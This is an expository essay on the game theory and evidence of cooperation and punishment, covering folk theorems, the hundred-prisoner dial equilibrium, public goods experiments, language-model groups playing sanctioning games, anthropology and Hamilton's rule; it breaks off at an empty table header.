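Renegotiation restricts the possible outcomes more in some other games. Farrell and Maskin analyse two firms that compete on price and would like to share the monopoly profit. Patient firms can sustain almost any division of it without renegotiation, but if they can renegotiate, each has to receive almost a third. Farrell and Maskin also construct a variant of stone-scissors-paper in which players who can renegotiate do no better than in a single round. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found an error in the proof of the general conditions and repaired the proof by making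 the conditions slightly more demanding. The penance equilibrium above doesn't depend on the faulty step, because one can check it directly.

Forgiveness matters even more when players make mistakes. A commenter on the post *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* observed that a single defection under grim trigger ruins the game for both players, and that strategies with some forgiveness do better in such cases. The table compares the three strategies when both players use the same one and each makes the wrong move 1 percent of the time.

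| Strategy | Lowest δ that deters defection without mistakes | Subgame perfect? | Long-run average payoff with 1 percent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1/2 | Yes | About 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2/3 | No | 2.25 |
| One round of penance | 2/3 | Yes | About 2.98 |

Under grim trigger, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average before the first mistake ends it. Under tit-for-tat, a mistake makes the players take turns retaliating until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads both to defect. In the long run, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, however rare mistakes are, as long as they sometimes happen.

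Penance works well here because both players can see who made the mistake. Cooperation is harder when they see only an unreliable sign of what the other did, such as a fall in sales that either a rival's secret discount or a weak market could have caused. If they never punished after a bad sign, nothing would deter cheating. They therefore have to punish sometimes when nobody has cheated, so harsh punishments lower their payoffs even when both cooperate. Fudenberg and Maskin mention a result by Radner, Myerson and Maskin that in such games, even very patient players may be unable to reach outcomes they could reach if they didn't discount the future at all.

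### The folk theorem

Conditional responses can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Suppose player 2 always cooperates while player 1 alternates between cooperating and defecting. Player 1 then averages about 4 per round and player 2 about 1.5. Player 2 would get only 1 per round if both players defected forever, so if it is patient enough, it keeps cooperating to avoid that outcome. With grim trigger as the punishment, this requires a δ of at least about 0.84, compared with 1/2 for mutual cooperation in every round.

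The folk theorem generalises this. If the players are patient enough, every feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax payoff is an equilibrium outcome. A similar theorem holds for programs that read each other's source code. The proofs differ mainly in how the players punish deviations.

In the oldest version, the others hold a deviator to its minimax payoff forever. This gives a Nash equilibrium, but the punishers may not want to carry out the punishment. In Modica's example, player 1 can gain 1 by deviating from an outcome that pays each player 6. Player 2 can then hold player 1 to 0, but only by accepting −1 in every round when it could get at least 1. Player 1 has no reason to believe that player 2 would do this.

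The economist James Friedman avoided the problem in 1971 by using a milder punishment. After any deviation, everyone plays a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game forever. No player gains by deviating from the punishment, because each is making its best reply in every round. Patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that they all prefer to that equilibrium. Grim trigger is Friedman's method applied to the prisoner's dilemma.

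Fudenberg and Maskin showed how to make harsher punishments credible. After a deviation in a two-player game, each player minimaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. If either deviates during the punishment, the punishment starts again. Both players carry it out because that is the quickest way back to the good outcome.

This may not work with three or more players, since they may not all be able to minimax one another at once. Fudenberg and Maskin instead have the others minimax the deviator for a while and then give each punisher a small permanent bonus. This requires a way to reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator. In one of their examples, that is impossible because the three players always receive identical payoffs. No subgame perfect equilibrium of that game gives the players less than 1/4 on average, although their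 minimax payoff is 0.

The bonus also keeps punishments from growing longer without end. Earlier proofs had players punish anyone who failed to punish, then anyone who failed to punish that failure, and so on. If punishing hurts the punisher more than the offender, each punishment has to last longer than the one before. Players who don't discount the future can threaten one another with punishments of any length, but players who do discount it give almost no weight to the distant rounds of a very long punishment.

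Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that players who discount future payoffs need only one punishment for each player, the worst subgame perfect equilibrium for that player. They can use it after any offence, large or small, and restart it if the offender resists. This result depends on the players moving simultaneously in each round. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, give examples of repeated games with sequential moves in which players have to tailor the punishment to the offence.

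### What harsher punishment adds

The claim that cooperation requires costly punishment is weak in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where withholding cooperation is enough. The one-shot equilibrium already gives each player its minimax payoff, so Friedman's punishment, a return to that equilibrium, can support every outcome the folk theorem allows.

Much the same is true of other games if the players are patient and can observe one another's moves. Friedman's method covers every outcome that all the players prefer to a one-shot equilibrium. The additional outcomes that harsher punishments make possible therefore leave at least one player no better off than in that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin mention two competing firms, where one produces a great deal and the other has to limit its output. The second firm would not accept this merely to avoid returning to ordinary competition.

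Harsher punishments are more useful when players are impatient. Modica considers two firms that each choose a low, medium or high output. If both choose low, they get 10 each, but if only one switches to medium, it gets 15. The only one-shot equilibrium is for both to choose medium, where they get 7 each. If both choose high, they get −15 each. The threat of a permanent return to medium output sustains low output when the discount factor δ is at least 5/8. The firms could instead threaten one round of high output followed by a return to low, repeating the high round if either firm doesn't choose high. This threat works when δ is at least 3/5.

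That is a small improvement for such a severe threat, because the firms must be willing to carry it out. The prospect of a round at −15 would deter a firm from breaking the agreement at any δ of at least 1/5. But once the punishment is due, a firm can avoid the loss for a round by choosing low output, so it will take part only if δ is at least 3/5.

Harm can also make cooperation possible in a game with a known end. Modica describes a two-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 4, and mutual defection gives each player 1. Each player also has a third action that leaves the other with at most −1. Suppose both players plan to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, but to use the harmful action in the second round if the other defected in the first. A player who follows the plan gets 3 + 1 = 4, while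 one who defects in the first round gets at most 4 − 1 = 3. The plan is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't subgame perfect, because the harmful action also lowers the payoff of the player who uses it and there is no later round to make up for the loss.

### A hundred prisoners with dials

The option to harm also makes much worse equilibria possible. In the game with barn-burning from the first section, each player's minimax payoff falls from 1 to −2. If the players are patient, the folk theorem then allows equilibria in which both average −1, which is worse than never cooperating. Barn-burning adds no mutually beneficial outcome that patient players couldn't already sustain.

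The LessWrong post *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, by the user jessicata, illustrates the danger with 100 prisoners who each have a dial that goes from 30 to 100. The temperature in Celsius is the average of the dials, and every prisoner's payoff is minus the temperature. In a single round, each prisoner should choose 30 whatever the others do, and this is also best for everyone. But suppose they all follow a rule that starts with a required setting of 99. If anyone goes below the required setting, it is 100 in the next round, and it returns to 99 after a round in which everyone complies.

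A prisoner who turns its dial down to 30 lowers the temperature to (99 × 99 + 30)/100, or 98.31. That round is 0.69 degrees cooler, but the next is at 100 instead of 99. If the prisoner refuses to join in the punishment and stays at 30, the temperature is 99.3 in every later round. Either way, a patient prisoner does better by leaving its dial at 99.

Several readers objected that nobody would have a reason to punish someone for cooling the room. The objection is correct for the version of the rule in *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, in which everyone chooses 100 forever after a deviation. Once that punishment has begun, a prisoner who chooses 30 suffers no further penalty, so the threat isn't credible. But under jessicata's rule, a prisoner who chooses 30 during the punishment lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees in that round and causes another round at 100, which is 1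 degree hotter than it would otherwise have been. If δ is at least 0.7, the prisoner does at least as well by punishing, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

The rule is fragile in other ways. If two prisoners choose 30 and stay there, the temperature can't rise above 98.6 even if all the others choose 100, so both are better off than before. The post *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* says that a single stubborn prisoner can undermine the rule, because once that prisoner has permanently triggered the maximum penalty, the others have nothing more to fear and can turn their dials down too. It also suggests a sturdier rule that starts at a lower temperature and adds a degree for each defector. If it starts at 89, the penalty doesn't reach its maximum until eleven prisoners defect.

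One reader simulated agents that started with random strategies and tended to switch to whatever had worked well. In all ten runs, every agent ended up choosing 30. This suggests that such a group is unlikely to fall into the hot equilibrium by accident, but it doesn't suggest that a group already in it would escape. Another commenter gave honour killings as a real example, since some parents kill their own children partly because they expect others to punish them if they don't.

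The folk theorem does not predict whether players will reach a good equilibrium or a bad one. The same kind of conditional response that lets two players cooperate can keep a hundred prisoners at 99 degrees when all of them would prefer to be cooler. The theorem therefore shows only that punishment could lead to cooperation.

### Threats that nobody has seen carried out

In an equilibrium without mistakes, players who cooperate never see the punishment that keeps them cooperating. Decades of peaceful trade therefore don't show that the traders would behave the same way if nobody could respond to cheating. But the traders may also lack evidence that anyone would respond.

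Spiegler's *Testing threats in repeated games* (2005) develops an equilibrium concept in which a player can forgo an immediate gain because of a threat only after testing the threat, by taking the gain once and seeing what happens. The concept is meant for people who must justify their conduct to others, such as a leader who first tries a conciliatory policy towards a hostile neighbour to show the public that it doesn't work. Players in this equilibrium don't always maximise their payoffs, because the tests reduce them.

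Grim trigger can't support cooperation under this requirement, because the first test sets off a punishment that never ends. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is still possible, but patient players need at least five rounds to build up to it. In one of Spiegler's examples, both players defect in rounds 1, 3 and 5. Player 2 cooperates alone in round 2, player 1 cooperates alone in round 4, and both cooperate from round 6 on. With the other payoffs used here, the example works if the payoff from mutual cooperation is slightly more than 3.

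Some forgiving strategies also fail. If each player punishes a defection for a fixed number of rounds, regardless of what the offender does meanwhile, the two players' tests interfere with each other. At least one player then makes a sacrifice that no tested threat can justify.

Testing can also eliminate bad equilibria. Spiegler proves that if a two-player game has a single one-shot equilibrium, and both players prefer it to every other outcome, they must play it in every round. This rules out the hot equilibria in a dial game with two prisoners. Both have to start at 30, and a prisoner could later justify turning its dial up only by a threat it had tested by staying at 30. But staying at 30 would only have led to another comfortable round. The proof doesn't extend to a hundred prisoners.

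## Who pays for punishment and what experiments show it achieves

When two players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other by withholding cooperation. In a larger group, a member who stops contributing to punish a cheat also hurts everyone who did their part. The group can instead penalise only the cheat, but then someone has to give up something to impose the penalty.

Economists study this problem with the public goods game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes a version that Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter used in 2008. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 per token while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, compared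 with 20 if nobody contributes. In a single round, a player still earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma with more players.

Experimenters can then add a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce another player's earnings. Each token spent on punishment commonly takes three from the target.

### The second-order problem

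Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The free-rider gets 44 tokens, 12 more than by contributing. The others must spend five tokens on punishment to take away more than this gain. If the free-rider then contributes everything in the next round, each of the others receives 8 extra tokens. A player who paid for the whole punishment gains 3 tokens overall, while one who paid for none of it gains 8, so each of them wants the free-rider punished but would rather somebody else did it.

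The problem gets worse in larger groups. With 12 players and the same total return of 1.6 per token, a lone punisher must spend six tokens to make free-riding unprofitable. If the free-rider then starts contributing, each of the others gains only 2.67 tokens a round, so the punisher needs three rounds of good behaviour to recover the cost. In the last round, or among strangers who will never meet again, the punisher recovers nothing.

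Costly punishment is itself a contribution to a public good, so group members have an incentive to leave it to others. This is known as the second-order problem. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe it in evolutionary terms: members who cooperate but never punish can exploit those who do both. Hobbes's sovereign faces a version of it too, since somebody has to pay the officers who collect the fines.

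Experimenters usually call any deduction that costs the punisher "costly punishment". This is broader than the strict sense of punishment, in which the target ends up worse off than with no cooperation at all. The free-rider above still has 29 tokens after losing 15, more than the 20 it would have had if nobody had contributed. The second-order problem arises under both definitions, because it depends on the cost to the punisher, not on the target's final payoff.

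### Punishing those who don't punish

One answer is to punish members who fail to punish. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed this idea in 1992 in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Suppose a group's rule is to contribute and to punish anyone who breaks any part of the rule, including the duty to punish. A member who skips its turn to punish saves one token but loses three if just one other member punishes it for that. When nearly everyone follows the rule, violations are rare, so a member loses far less by following the rule than by breaking it.

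The "anything else" in the title is a serious qualification because, as with the hundred prisoners and their dials, the argument would work equally well for a harmful rule, such as one that forbade contributing. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, notes that a group may fail to adopt a beneficial practice merely because aggressive moralists think it is wrong.

Boyd and Richerson's rule also works only once it is common. A lone punisher among free-riders has to punish all of them without help. If the punisher gains more than it loses by punishing, punishment may spread at first, but Henrich and Boyd report that in the 1992 analysis it can't exceed a modest frequency, because once some members punish, the rest can benefit without doing so themselves.

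Henrich and Boyd's solution relies on conformity. When cooperation is common, punishers seldom have to act, so they earn only slightly less than group members who never punish. A weak tendency to copy the majority can outweigh that difference. This explains why punishment might persist, but conformity does not help a practice that is still rare.

### When punishing benefits the punisher

Andy Gardner and Stuart West argued in 2004 that punishment evolves only if punishers receive more cooperation than non-punishers do. If deterrence benefits everyone equally, punishers gain no more than non-punishers, yet they alone bear the burden of punishing. Punishers must therefore get a larger share of the benefit. For instance, other players might recognise them and treat them better, or punishers might tend to live in groups with other punishers. On this view, solving the second-order problem means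 explaining how punishing brings the punisher this extra cooperation.

*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models people who punish defectors together. In earlier models, each punisher acted alone and automatically after every defection. Here, members of a group of 18 can first signal that they are willing to punish, and signalling lowers their own payoff. A punisher with threshold *τ* punishes only if at least *τ* others have signalled. When punishers are rare, signalling is therefore their only loss.

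Punishers also lose less by acting together. If *n* of them punish one defector, each loses *k*/*n*², where *k* is the loss to someone acting alone. Two punishers thus lose *k*/4 each and *k*/2 in total, while four lose *k*/16 each and *k*/4 in total. This is assumed because a heavily outnumbered target can do little harm in return.

A punisher gains from its role only in a group with exactly *τ* + 1 punishers, where the others would stop punishing without it and cooperation would collapse. In a group with fewer punishers its signal is wasted, and in a group with more it would have benefited from cooperation anyway. Natural selection therefore favours punishers only when enough groups are exactly at the threshold. As punishers become more common, more groups have more than they need, and the population settles at a mixture of punishers and non-punishers.

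This meets Gardner and West's condition. A punisher counts towards its own group's threshold, so it is in a cooperating group more often than a non-punisher is. In randomly formed groups, a punisher's gain from this extra cooperation exactly offsets its loss from punishing when the mix of punishers and non-punishers is stable. The punishers aren't altruists in that case, although they make the population better off.

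It is harder to explain how the practice gets started. If group members are unrelated and threshold groups are too rare, selection eliminates punishers. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles therefore assume a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups, so punishers are slightly more likely than chance to share a group. If cooperating creates four times as much benefit as the cooperator gives up, punishers with a threshold of one, two or three can spread from very low numbers. If it creates only twice as much, they can't, though they can persist once common. With a threshold of three, four punishers among 18 members are enough, and groups achieve about two-thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring.

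This arrangement survives members who cooperate whenever they see enough signals but never punish. They do better than the original non-punishers and replace them. But they can't replace the punishers, because if punishers became rarer, more groups would be at the threshold, where punishing is worthwhile. The weak points are the assumptions about how hard it is to punish and to signal. If punishing together were no easier than punishing alone, punishers would have to be much more common before the practice was stable. If signalling were too easy, liars could signal to set off the punishment and then leave others to carry it out.

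### What people do in the laboratory

In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested Hobbes's claim that agreements need enforcement. Groups of eight drew on a shared resource that gave lower returns the more the group took. With no communication and no fines, the groups achieved 21 percent of the maximum net yield. The option to fine one another raised this to 37 percent, but only 9 percent after subtracting the fines and the fees for imposing them. Groups that could talk repeatedly but couldn't fine anyone achieved about 73 percent. Those that talked and chose to set up a system of fines achieved 93 percent, or 90 percent after its costs.

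In this experiment, groups that could punish but had no agreement therefore did worse than groups with neither, while groups with an agreement but no punishment did fairly well. This counts against the claim that cooperation requires costly punishment. It doesn't count against the weaker claim that cooperation requires conditional responses, because members could still respond to a breach by taking more themselves.

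Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter designed an experiment in 2002 to remove the selfish reasons for punishing. They put 240 students in groups of four and changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. A student who punished a free-rider could therefore benefit only strangers. Many students punished anyway, and contributions rose, but they fell when punishment was unavailable. Guala reports other experiments in which people punish in single-round games or as bystanders who have lost nothing, though in these cases punishment doesn't always raise average cooperation.

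Anger and pleasure seem to partly explain why people pay to punish. Guala cites brain-imaging studies that link costly punishment to an impulsive reaction against injustice and to pleasure in punishing people who break norms. If payoffs represent everything an agent cares about, a student who pays a token to hurt a free-rider may not be making a sacrifice. These feelings solve the second-order problem for people who have them, but not for an agent that cares only about tokens.

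The same feelings can work against cooperation. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran their game with 16 groups of participants from cities around the world. Teo reports that in the data from St. Gallen in Switzerland, the option to punish raised average contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens. But in some of the other cities, people often punished those who had contributed as much as they had or more. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* notes that such punishment is more common in countries with a lower GDP. Where it is common, players who contribute can still lose money to punishment, so punishment gives people little reason to contribute. Boyd and Richerson's theoretical result that punishment can sustain "anything else" therefore also describes a practical problem.

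Most of these experiments also prevent targets from retaliating, which makes punishment look more effective. When experimenters allow retaliation, targets avenge about a quarter of the sanctions they receive, according to Guala. Cooperation then falls to roughly the level of games without punishment, and groups earn some of the lowest payoffs in any public goods experiment.

### Contributions and welfare

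Punishment can increase cooperation and still leave a group worse off. At the usual rate, a punisher spends one token to take three from the target, so the group loses four. In the four-player game, each extra token contributed adds only 0.6 tokens to the group's total earnings. Contributions therefore have to rise by nearly seven tokens for each token spent on punishment before the group breaks even. The group can come out ahead if a few early sanctions change behaviour for a long time, but not if players have to keep punishing.

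In 2008, Anna Dreber and colleagues added a punishment option to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The option increased cooperation but not average earnings. The players who earned the most tended not to punish, and usually responded to defection by withholding cooperation. Punishing may not have caused the lower earnings, since players with uncooperative partners had more occasion to punish and would have earned less anyway.

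In 2009, David Rand and colleagues compared punishment with rewards in a repeated public goods game. Rewards kept contributions as high as punishment did and led to higher earnings. Each reward was worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver, so exchanging rewards was a second profitable form of cooperation. The result still shows that players can sustain contributions by making benefits conditional. A player who withholds a reward from a free-rider saves money and gives the free-rider a reason to contribute.

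Small differences in design may explain why such studies disagree. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20 players), length (1 to 30 rounds), the return on contributions, and whether players could talk. The study tested each version with and without punishment, collecting 147,618 decisions from 7,100 people under 360 conditions.

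The study had two waves. The first covered 320 conditions, mostly with a single game each, and the second tested the resulting predictions in 40 new conditions with 8 to 12 games each. Efficiency in the table is a group's earnings on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone contributes everything.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of tokens contributed, first wave** | 73% | 80% |
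| **Share of tokens contributed, second wave** | 74% | 82% |
| **Efficiency, first wave** | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| **Efficiency, second wave** | 0.72 | 0.68 |

On average, punishment raised contributions and lowered welfare. The welfare loss in the second wave is small enough that it could be due to chance. The effects also differed greatly between conditions. In the second wave, punishment lowered efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

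The ability to communicate was the best predictor of whether punishment helped or hurt a group. Alsobay and colleagues tested each feature's importance by scrambling its values and checking how much worse their statistical model predicted the new games. Scrambling communication increased the error by 60 percent, more than three times the increase from scrambling any other feature. Punishment worked better in groups that could talk, and longer games made it more effective only in those groups. This fits Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's result and the model of people who coordinate before they punish. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and avoid punishing arbitrarily, though their experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

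Knowing the price of punishment and the damage it does hardly improved the predictions, even though researchers have studied these two factors more than almost any others. None of the 500 laypeople and 53 academics asked to forecast the outcomes did as well as the statistical model, and the academics' average forecast was barely better than assuming the same result for every game.

The 73 percent that people contributed without costly punishment may be the most informative result on whether cooperation requires it. Many of these games still let people respond to one another through communication, rewards or repeated interaction.

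### Choosing to live under sanctions

If punishment is wasteful, people might avoid groups that practise it. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with 84 students, who played 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. In each round, every student first joined either an institution with sanctions or one without. The members of each institution then played a public goods game among themselves. Each member had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned a total of 1.6 tokens to the members. Afterwards everyone received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning institution could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished.

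In the first round, only 37 percent chose the institution with sanctions, and they earned 39.2 tokens on average, compared with 44.3 in the other institution. By the last round, 93 percent had chosen sanctions, and members earned 51.4 tokens with them and 41.9 without. The most anyone could earn if all cooperated was 52.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Participants migrated towards sanctions in all seven. The table shows the results of the last round.

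| Laboratory | Share choosing sanctions | Contribution with / without sanctions | Earnings with / without sanctions | Tokens lost to sanctions, per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 | 0.2 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 41.8 | 1.6 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 / 3.4 | 50.6 / 42.0 | 0.7 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 | 6.0 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 / 2.1 | 49.1 / 41.3 | 1.9 |
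| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 | 1.1 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 | 5.0 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 | 1.8 |

The last column follows from the rules of the game. Members who contribute an average of *c* tokens earn an average of 40 + 0.6*c* before sanctions. Rewards only move tokens from one member to another, so any shortfall from that amount must come from punishment. In the original study, punishment reduced earnings by 8.6 tokens per member in the first round and only 0.2 in the last. Most of the losses came at the beginning, when some members were still testing the threat of punishment.

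The replications in Oxford and Warsaw didn't meet the conditions for success that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. Members in Warsaw contributed almost as much as those in Nuremberg, but they were still punishing one another heavily in the last round, which used up nearly half of what they had gained by contributing. In Oxford, sanctions cost members about 70 percent of those gains.

These experiments are good evidence that people can come to prefer a regime with sanctions and profit from it, but weaker evidence that punishment itself is responsible. People chose their own institution, so the few who remained without sanctions at the end may have been unusually uncooperative. The sanctioning institution also offered rewards. Nobody could choose an institution in which members talked to each other or expelled free-riders, which Lo Iacono and colleagues suggest testing next.

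About one in five members who contributed heavily also punished members who contributed little, and the others left the punishing to them. The second-order problem therefore remained, but a minority of willing punishers was enough, much as in the model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles.

### Groups of language models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave groups of seven language models the same choice of institutions for 15 rounds. Some groups did about as well as people. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B joined the institution with sanctions in nearly every round and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 among the students in the original study. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. GPT-4o almost never punished and still earned 48.1 tokens a round.

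Models trained to reason at length before answering often did worse. Copies of o1-mini eventually stopped contributing. One copy's stated reason was that, without any mechanism to enforce cooperation, it could earn the most by free-riding. A group of o3-mini models on the highest reasoning setting contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned only 37, less than the 40 each would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran that setting only once, and all their models date from 2024 or early 2025.

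It isn't clear that the successful models were responding to incentives. Teo had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play the game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter used. Without punishment, human contributions fell over the ten rounds, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Adding punishment had a large effect in St. Gallen but made no difference to what the models gave in the last round. An agent that contributes regardless of what the others do needs no punishment, but it isn't the self-interested agent Hobbes wrote about.

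### Whether people pay to punish outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala accepts that people in experiments pay to punish others, and that this reveals something about their motives. But he objects to the conclusion economists and anthropologists often draw from this, that the same behaviour sustains cooperation in everyday life. In most experiments, anonymity protects the punisher and paying to punish is the only way to express disapproval, whereas people outside the laboratory have other options.

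Guala separates the absolute cost of punishing, which is what the punisher loses, from the relative cost, which is how much worse off the punisher is than others who did not punish. A group that shares the work of punishing equally can eliminate the relative cost even when the absolute cost is high. No one is then better off than the punishers, so the second-order problem largely disappears, provided that everyone takes part.

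His main evidence comes from small societies without a central authority, where one would most expect private punishment to matter. Anthropologists have found plenty of violence in such societies, but most of it concerns sexual rivalry, and it tends to split groups rather than hold them together. When someone doesn't share or work, others usually gossip about them, mock them, or avoid them. The Hadza of Tanzania commonly say they move away from a stingy person instead of making that person leave.

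The anthropologist Polly Wiessner collected 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. She found that 8 percent had bad consequences for the punishers and took this as cautious support for the theory of costly punishment. Guala replies that her figure includes broken friendships and the loss of a member who was driven out. Only 2 percent of the episodes became physical, and none caused serious injury. By his count, the punishers' material losses were close to zero. This may understate the harm to them, because a broken friendship can seriously hurt someone who depends on neighbours for food.

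Guala's best example comes from Colin Turnbull's study of the Mbuti, who hunt in the forests of the Congo. The men stand in an arc with nets while the women drive animals towards them. One hunter, Cephu, secretly moved his net in front of the other men's nets and caught the first animal. The others found out and ridiculed him on the way home. At a meeting, one of them told him that he was free to leave if he thought himself too important to be their equal. Cephu's band of a few families was too small to hunt alone, so he apologised and handed over the meat. The others even emptied his wife's cooking pot. Later that evening, someone brought his family some food.

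The punishment was material, but the punishers lost almost nothing by imposing it. They acted together, so Cephu couldn't retaliate, and they ate what they took from him. He gave in at the prospect of exclusion, the same danger that Hobbes described in his reply to the Foole.

Guala argues that large societies also reduce the cost of punishing. Modern states forbid private revenge and pay police officers to enforce the law, and communities that manage a common resource often set up institutions to coordinate sanctions. He finds no good evidence that uncoordinated, costly punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory, though he grants that the data are too poor to rule it out.

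Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Peter Richerson answered him in a commentary published with his article, *The Punishment That Sustains Cooperation Is Often Coordinated and Costly*. They say the experiments, which were never meant as miniature societies, show that people have motives to cooperate and to punish free-riders, and that behaviour in the laboratory predicts how the same people cooperate outside it. They also maintain that in small societies without formal coercion, disciplining defectors is essential to cooperation and often requires some sacrifice from the punishers.

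Mathew and Boyd found a strong case of collective punishment among the Turkana, herders in East Africa who raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. Several hundred warriors may join a raid, and most of them are neither relatives nor close associates. A man who deserts or hangs back in battle exposes the others to danger but can still share in the benefits. The community judges such men, and their age-mates may tie them up and beat them. Beating a man takes effort and risks his resentment, but the punishers act as a group with community approval, which keeps the risk to each of them low.

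Both sides think that effective punishment is usually coordinated, and Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's 2010 model depends on coordination reducing what punishers lose by punishing. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the remaining loss is large enough to matter, and nobody has measured it well. If Guala is right, the second-order problem is less serious in practice than in most experiments, because people have found ways to punish others at little loss to themselves.

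But a punishment can harm its target severely even when each punisher gives up little to carry it out. A beating by a dozen age-mates, for example, can leave a Turkana deserter worse off than if he had never joined the raid. Guala's evidence that people rarely give up much to punish therefore doesn't show that cooperation depends only on mild sanctions. Exclusion turned out to be less dangerous for Cephu than for Hobbes's Foole, since Cephu's clan later left the group and joined another band of hunters.

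## Cooperation among relatives and chosen partners

Animals often help their relatives with no prospect of repayment, even where nobody could punish them for refusing. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that cooperation requires punishment. Biologists explain such help by kin selection, a theory William Hamilton published in 1964. In this theory, a gene can spread by making its carriers help relatives, because those relatives are likely to carry the same gene.

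### Hamilton's rule

Suppose that animals interact in pairs and that a gene makes its carriers help their partners. Helping lowers the helper's expected number of offspring by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*. A share *f* of the population carries the gene. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely than chance two animals are to share a gene. We can therefore treat partners as having the same gene by descent with probability *r* and as randomly matched with probability 1 − *r*.

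A carrier's partner then carries the gene with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*f*, and a non-carrier's partner carries it with probability (1 − *r*)*f*. A carrier's expected payoff is *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*f*] − *c*, and a non-carrier's is *b*(1 − *r*)*f*. The difference is *rb* − *c*, so the gene spreads if *rb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule. Because *f* cancels out, the rule is the same whether helpers are rare or common.

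In a donation game where *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, two helpers get 2 each, two non-helpers get 0, and a lone helper gets −1 while its partner gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma for unrelated players, but the gene for helping spreads if relatedness, *r*, is above 1/3. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so *rb* is 1.5, which is greater than *c*. Half-siblings (1/4) and cousins (1/8) are not related closely enough. Full siblings make no threats, and carriers of the gene help even a sibling that never helps back.

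### Relatives in the standard prisoner's dilemma

In the donation game, helping has the same effects whatever the partner does, but with the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 against a defector and by 2 against a cooperator. One way to include relatedness is to add *r* times the partner's payoff to the player's own, a method that *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (2014) traces to a hint by Hamilton in 1971. A player's weighted payoffs are then as follows.

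| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 + 3*r* | 5*r* |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 + *r* |

Cooperating is the better response to a defector if *r* is above 1/4, but to a cooperator only if *r* is above 2/3. Cooperation is therefore dominant only above 2/3, which includes clones (*r* = 1) but not full siblings (*r* = 1/2). A player whose sibling cooperates gets 4.5 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the sibling defects, the player gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. Each sibling does best by doing the opposite of the other, so in some equilibria one exploits the other.

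The derivation of Hamilton's rule used a different method, assortative matching, which is based on how often cooperators meet each other. For the same payoffs, this method gives cooperators an advantage if 2*r* > (1 − *r*)(1 + *f*), where *r* is relatedness and *f* is the fraction of the population that cooperates. The required relatedness rises from 1/3 when cooperators are rare to 1/2 when nearly everyone cooperates. If relatedness is between these values, a population can settle at a mix of cooperators and defectors. Marshall, in *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games*, calculates that with an *r* of 5/12 it settles at three cooperators for every four defectors.

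| Relatedness needed for cooperation | Donation game (*b* = 3, *c* = 1) | Standard dilemma, partners defect | Standard dilemma, partners cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
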